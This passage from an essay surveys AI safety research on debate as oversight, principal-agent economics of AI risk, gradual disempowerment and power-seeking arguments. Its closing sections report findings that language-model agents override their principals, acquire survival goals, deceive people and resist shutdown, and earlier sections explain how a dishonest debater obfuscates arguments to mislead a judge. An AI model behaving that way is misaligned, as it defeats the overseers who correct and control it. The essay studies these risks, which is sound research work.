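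Cross-examination helped, but it did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building one in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then supports the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or collected many false claims that nobody has refuted. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

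Their simplest illustration uses a number with hundreds of digits. Quick tests can prove, without finding any factors, that such a number has smaller factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by splitting the range where the smallest factor must lie into two parts and claiming that neither part contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who knew which one would be well on the way to factoring the number, and factoring it may be practically impossible. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that honest arguments could be just as long and fragile.

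This undercut the mathematical case for debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that, with perfect debaters, a judge who could only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Cross-examination extended the result to an even larger class. But both proofs assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. Experts are often right to be confident for reasons they could never explain step by step to a layperson, so debate would leave out a lot of useful knowledge. The same limit applies to iterated amplification.

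The physics results may overstate the danger. The puzzles were designed to be counterintuitive, and more experienced physicists might have found the flaws. The debaters also couldn't run experiments, which is how physicists settle many such disputes.

### Debates about hidden stories

A group at New York University started with an easier task. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. They had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that writers had selected for each answer, and some saw the writers' arguments too. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of workers said they had started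 ignoring the arguments because they found them misleading.

The arguments may have failed to help judges because neither writer could answer the other. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals, gave judges five minutes for each decision, and kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. These judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

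*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judge never saw the story, only arguments and verified quotations, and decided when to stop. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In debates, GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's arguments. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, which made them easy for judges to spot in consultancies.

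That study also asked judges for probabilities, and these were less impressive. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes and deducted a little for each extra round. A judge who gave even odds at the start would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, and those in the other three conditions scored worse than −1. Judges picked the right answer most of the time but were overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

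About three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported a clear benefit from debate between AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language models wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one trained human judges, again unable to read the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Extra skill therefore helped the honest side more, which supports the central assumption of debate, at least for these stories.

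| Experiment | What the judge could see of the story | Comparison | Correct with debate | Correct in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | Story and quotations, no arguments | 68–72%, by question type | 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72% | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% | 74% |
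| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 88% | 78% |

Hidden information probably explains much of the difference. A judge who can skim the story and already has the best quotations has little to gain from an argument. Michael and colleagues also credit the length of their debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions, but later evidence for either factor is weak. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), model judges did as well with one round of debate as with two.

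Certified quotations matter too, because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They also keep arguments short and tied to a text, which may be why Michael and colleagues saw little of the obfuscation that had been a problem in the physics debates.

The choice of comparison also makes debate look better. Few real advisers are wrong half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes criticism of consultancy as a benchmark and instead tests ways of helping people who deal with an "open" consultant, one free to choose which answer to defend. A fairer comparison shows the judge two separately written arguments, one for each side. The self-play experiments did this with models trained for each format. In the one-round version, the judge saw the same layout either way,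 but verdicts were more accurate when the models had trained to win debates, so some of the benefit comes from how debate training changes the arguments.

### Results and repairs since 2025

Newer experiments use questions on which judges may already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged controversial factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate, about the same as an ordinary GPT-4o judge. Model judges instructed to adopt human-like personas reached 78.5%. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

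The largest recent set of human experiments had more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Despite this improvement, judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, far from the 90% accuracy that Barnes and Christiano wanted. The result compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, so it does not show that debate works better than a good explanation. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the increase in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0 and is therefore no evidence of a carry-over.

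Weaker AI judges did not improve in those experiments. Khan and colleagues' model judges had improved a great deal, but they were about as capable as the debaters and lacked only the text of a story. Quoting the right passage may not be enough for a judge who lacks expertise. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains for weak model judges in subjects with checkable answers.

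Meanwhile, theorists have worked on obfuscated arguments. In 2025, researchers at UK AISI, Irving's institute, proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim.

With this change, the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. In the factoring example, an estimator who cannot tell which half of the range contains the factor can give each claim a probability of about 50%, which is too low for the two together to support the conclusion. If the dishonest prover cannot factor the number either, it has no reliable way to show which estimate is wrong. The mathematical guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities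 do not change the conclusion, and some sound arguments may not be stable. Human judges would also have to understand disputes about probabilities, and the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured suggests that this will not be easy.

### Who did the work

None of these experiments has a known link to Ngo's list, so they are parallel work. Ought began before he published it, and Barnes, whom Ngo thanks for helping to compile it, was already working on debate at OpenAI. Any influence at that stage probably ran from the experiments to the list. Later, Barnes and Christiano thanked Ngo for helpful conversations, and Akbir Khan credited both Ngo and Barnes with formative discussions over the years.

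Several of the most useful findings needed skill in studying people. Parrish and colleagues rotated workers through the conditions and planted easy questions to catch those who weren't paying attention, which makes their negative result hard to dismiss. Ought had ten academics review its experiments. But the results on persuasiveness and self-play required people who could build and train AI debaters. Machine learning researchers also ran much of the human work, including Khan and colleagues' study, which took more than a thousand hours of judging. This fits Gates's estimate that there were very few specialised jobs for social scientists.

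Legal scholarship can also help. Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial trials, in which the better-funded or more skilful advocate may win regardless of the facts. AI developers can avoid part of that problem by having the same model argue both sides. They still need to know when hearing two opposing accounts of the facts leads a judge to the truth, a question critics of the courts have written about since at least the 1930s.

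## Economists and philosophers on the case for AI risk

Two of Ngo's questions about understanding safety problems mostly need careful argument, which suits economists and philosophers. One is whether economists could restate the fear of losing control to influence-seeking AI in economic terms. The other is what the strongest arguments are that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, and which steps in them are weakest.

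### What an agent earns from being hard to watch

Suppose a business owner hires a manager for a project that earns 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 40% of the time if not. The manager finds the effort of working hard as bad as losing 10, and has no better offer. If the owner could watch the manager, the owner would pay 10 for hard work and keep 70 on average.

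An owner who can't watch the manager has to pay for results. Hard work raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and it is worthwhile for the manager only if that increase is worth at least 10 to them, so the bonus for success must be at least 25. With a bonus of 25, the manager collects 20 on average for effort worth 10. The surplus of 10 is called an information rent, or agency rent, and the owner's average profit falls to 60.

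The manager's rent grows as results become a weaker sign of effort. If a lazy manager would succeed half the time, the bonus has to be about 33 and the rent rises to about 17. If a lazy manager would succeed 60% of the time, the bonus has to be 50, and the owner does better to offer no bonus and accept laziness. The manager then earns no rent, but the owner still makes 10 less than with perfect observation. An owner who understands the situation can always limit the loss by not paying a bonus.

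### Would cleverer agents leave us worse off?

A few months before Ngo published his list, Christiano described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In one, AI systems get better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as company profits or a low number of complaints about the police, and these goals drift away from what people want. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, because such systems do well on whatever tests people set. Eventually many of them fail together and people can't recover.

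The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He took Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents, but thought rents were more likely to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. An agent who produces twice as much may take twice as much, which still leaves the principal (the person the agent works for) better off. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that abler candidates would leave the child worse off.

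The wording of Ngo's question suggests he had this exchange in mind. The most careful attempt to settle it was *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who later built the takeoff model. They consulted Christiano, Hanson and several economists. They do not mention Ngo's list, so this is parallel work.

Christiano said he did not expect unusual rents. He expected AI systems to grow rich on ordinary ones, and compared the result to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still lose some of their share of influence over the future, and might lose much more in a conflict. Agency models don't cover these losses. If a worker saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent. Hanson's objection relies on agency models, so it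 doesn't apply to Christiano's scenario, but those models can't support the scenario either.

They could help work out how large the rents would be, which matters because an AI system that earns none will stay poor. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if easy copying makes AI systems compete. Wei Dai asked in the comments why competition would not remove rents entirely, and pointed to a standard model that has none. In the example above, a rival manager cannot win the job by accepting a smaller bonus, because the smaller bonus would not be worth working for. A rival who paid the owner 10 up front could win it, and the rent would disappear. Whether competition removes rents therefore depends on what agents can pay or forfeit, which isn't obvious for an AI. After Dai's question, Carlier and Davidson weakened their claim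 that agents will get rents to say only that agents could.

### What the models assume

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, which they associate with Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In it, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never foresaw. Nearly all agency models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. If the manager has a third option, which guarantees the bonus and ruins the business, an owner who doesn't know about it will offer the same contract as before and lose everything. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, thought such conclusions followed so directly that economists had little reason to study them.

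Hanson objected that real employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. He thought that people who believe unawareness is the problem should build the models. That is a reasonable request, but the models would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether the designers of a particular AI had overlooked something.

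The assumption about ability damages Hanson's case more. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson's child monarch is an example of this situation, and he supported his view of it with intuition. One reader, who otherwise praised the essay, noted that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched, which matters because their conclusion depends on having found so few papers.

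Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that institutions might be unable to restrain advanced AI, in which case Hanson's evidence would not apply. Carlier and Davidson answered that people would quickly stop using AI systems that broke their agreements. A commenter doubted this, since people might tolerate small losses in exchange for large benefits, or might get no warning before a serious betrayal. Another suggested that the real "contract" is the motivation developers build into the system, which no court has to enforce. But developers would then have to get that motivation right.

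Legal scholars and economists have studied a similar difficulty in contracts, which cannot cover every eventuality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes using research on incomplete contracts to understand alignment. Courts and shared customs can fill the gaps in a contract between people. A goal written for an AI has gaps too, and it is much less clear what would fill them. Studying these gaps may be a more promising use of economics than estimating rents, since it starts with what the principal failed to foresee.

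Later work applies the agency framework to language models. A commenter on Hanson's post described an experiment by S. Phelps and R. Ranson (2023), in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly than GPT-3.5 to its earlier alignment training, so an agent can defy its principal without being greedy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the framework to AI systems that delegate to each other. It argues that several terms safety researchers use for scheming, or pursuing hidden goals, describe concepts already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people. This is close to the restatement Ngo asked for, although neither work has a known link to his list. Shared definitions do not solve the problem of a principal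 who is much less capable than the agent.

### Losing control without a villain

Ngo's question also covers structural loss of control, in which no single system is to blame and no AI has to deceive anyone or want power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe this in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to object. These effects reinforce each other, for example when firms that employ almost nobody spend their profits on influencing legislation.

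A principal-agent model is a poor fit for competitive pressure to automate. The owner in the example can always stop paying the manager, but a firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that automates. Carlier and Davidson suggested public economics for cases like this, where competition pushes people to take risks that affect everyone. States funded by oil revenue may be a useful comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens.

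The obvious objection is that people would still own the machines and have the vote, so they could tax the profits and share them out. Political scientists and historians are as well placed as economists to study whether people would keep those rights once nobody needed their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* has no known link to Ngo's list either. It makes the structural half of his question more precise but doesn't estimate how likely the outcome is.

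### Stating the argument in full

Ngo answered the other question himself in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). His argument has four premises: people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and these agents will control humanity's future. He called it the second species argument, after the idea that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.

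Much of the report is about what would make an AI an agent. Ngo divides agency into self-awareness, planning, choosing actions for their consequences, caring about large-scale outcomes, coherence and flexibility. A system could have some of these traits and lack others, so high intelligence alone does not establish the premise about goals. He was also returning to his question about how to make the concept of agency more useful.

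Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a longer analysis, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2021. He calls Ngo's report probably the most similar existing analysis to his own and thanks Ngo for comments. Ngo wrote that report after the list, and Carlsmith's analysis has no known link to the list itself. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

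| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that beats the best people at important tasks, makes plans and understands how power would affect them | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work instead |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | Tests may expose the flaws, and successful deception may be rare |
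| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt a response first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Even a very costly failure is far from total loss of control |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Carlsmith had not thought about this premise much |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith warned that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that using low and high guesses for each premise gave results from 0.1% to 40%. He also worried that splitting an argument into many steps can make the total too low, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

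In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10% without revising the probabilities of the individual premises. Treating the first premise as certain would raise the product only to about 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the others too.

Carlsmith thought the comparison with chimpanzees was suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the AI they build. His own argument, which doesn't require an extremely fast takeoff, relies on the claim that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, because power helps it achieve that goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful.

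### From having goals to seeking power

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose between two other states. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and nobody knows which is worth which. Staying on is the better choice in four of the six ways to assign the points. Their theorems extend this to more complicated environments, where keeping more options open tends to be the better choice.

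David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that such results are not nearly enough to support the case for catastrophe. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

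He develops the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. The agent counts sheep there and can never leave. If Dreamland has four states and there are two outside it, the best of the six is in Dreamland two times out of three, so by Turner's method of counting, most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, designers could easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. The second possibility is the more serious problem for the theorems, because what an agent wants should not depend on how an engineer divides the world into states.

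Thorstad also objects to treating goals as if they were assigned at random. He values helping an old woman across the road and abhors robbing her. Someone could hold the opposite values, but he was never at much risk of becoming that person. An AI that learns from well-chosen examples might likewise have little chance of acquiring murderous goals.

This depends on how reliably training produces good values, and Thorstad's evidence on that is thin. He asked GPT-4o, already an old model by 2026, whether it would give everyone tumours for research so as to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for sensible reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise the right thing to say, but Thorstad himself had pointed out in 2024 that understanding morality is different from being motivated by it. An answer in a conversation is also weak evidence about what an agent will do over a long task. His criticisms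 show that the theorems don't establish the catastrophic claim, but they leave open whether it is true.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the thesis. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position offers every option another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger position improves on the smaller in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get it.

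Real choices usually involve giving something up, and the thesis may then fail to predict what an agent will choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions that affect which of four outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 50% chance, leaving the others at one in six each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, which guarantees that it is satisfied, while the second leaves a one-in-six chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50% chance instead of one in three. Neither position is more powerful in a way that lets us predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

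Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants, unless the alternative is already very good or the agent would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. The thesis is much less informative when there are many rivals, seeking power is dangerous, and nobody can hope for total control. Takeoff speed therefore matters again, since a system is more likely to have a chance at near-absolute power if it pulls far ahead of the others. Tarsney does not argue that AI goals will resemble random ones, and he leaves open how hard alignment will be.

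Neither philosopher's work has a known link to the list, but one of the arguments Thorstad criticises comes from a chapter that Ngo wrote with the philosopher Adam Bales.

Observations of real agents can now supplement these arguments. In January 2026, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cited recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as survival, and are willing to deceive people and other agents. Such behaviour makes GPT-4o's polite refusal much less reassuring. It also supports Thorstad's middle claim, that agents are likely to pursue some of these intermediate aims, without any assumption about random goals, but it does not show that they would pursue them no matter how much this harmed humanity.

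Resistance to shutdown also doesn't establish why an agent resists. It might want to survive in order to finish its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, or it might be imitating the many people and fictional machines in its training data who want to live. Researchers could vary the task to find out. An agent that resists only while it has work left probably treats survival as a means, and one that still resists when the work is done has some other motive. Neither result would reveal much about an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney expects the instrumental convergence thesis to be most predictive in that case, but nobody could safely run the experiment.
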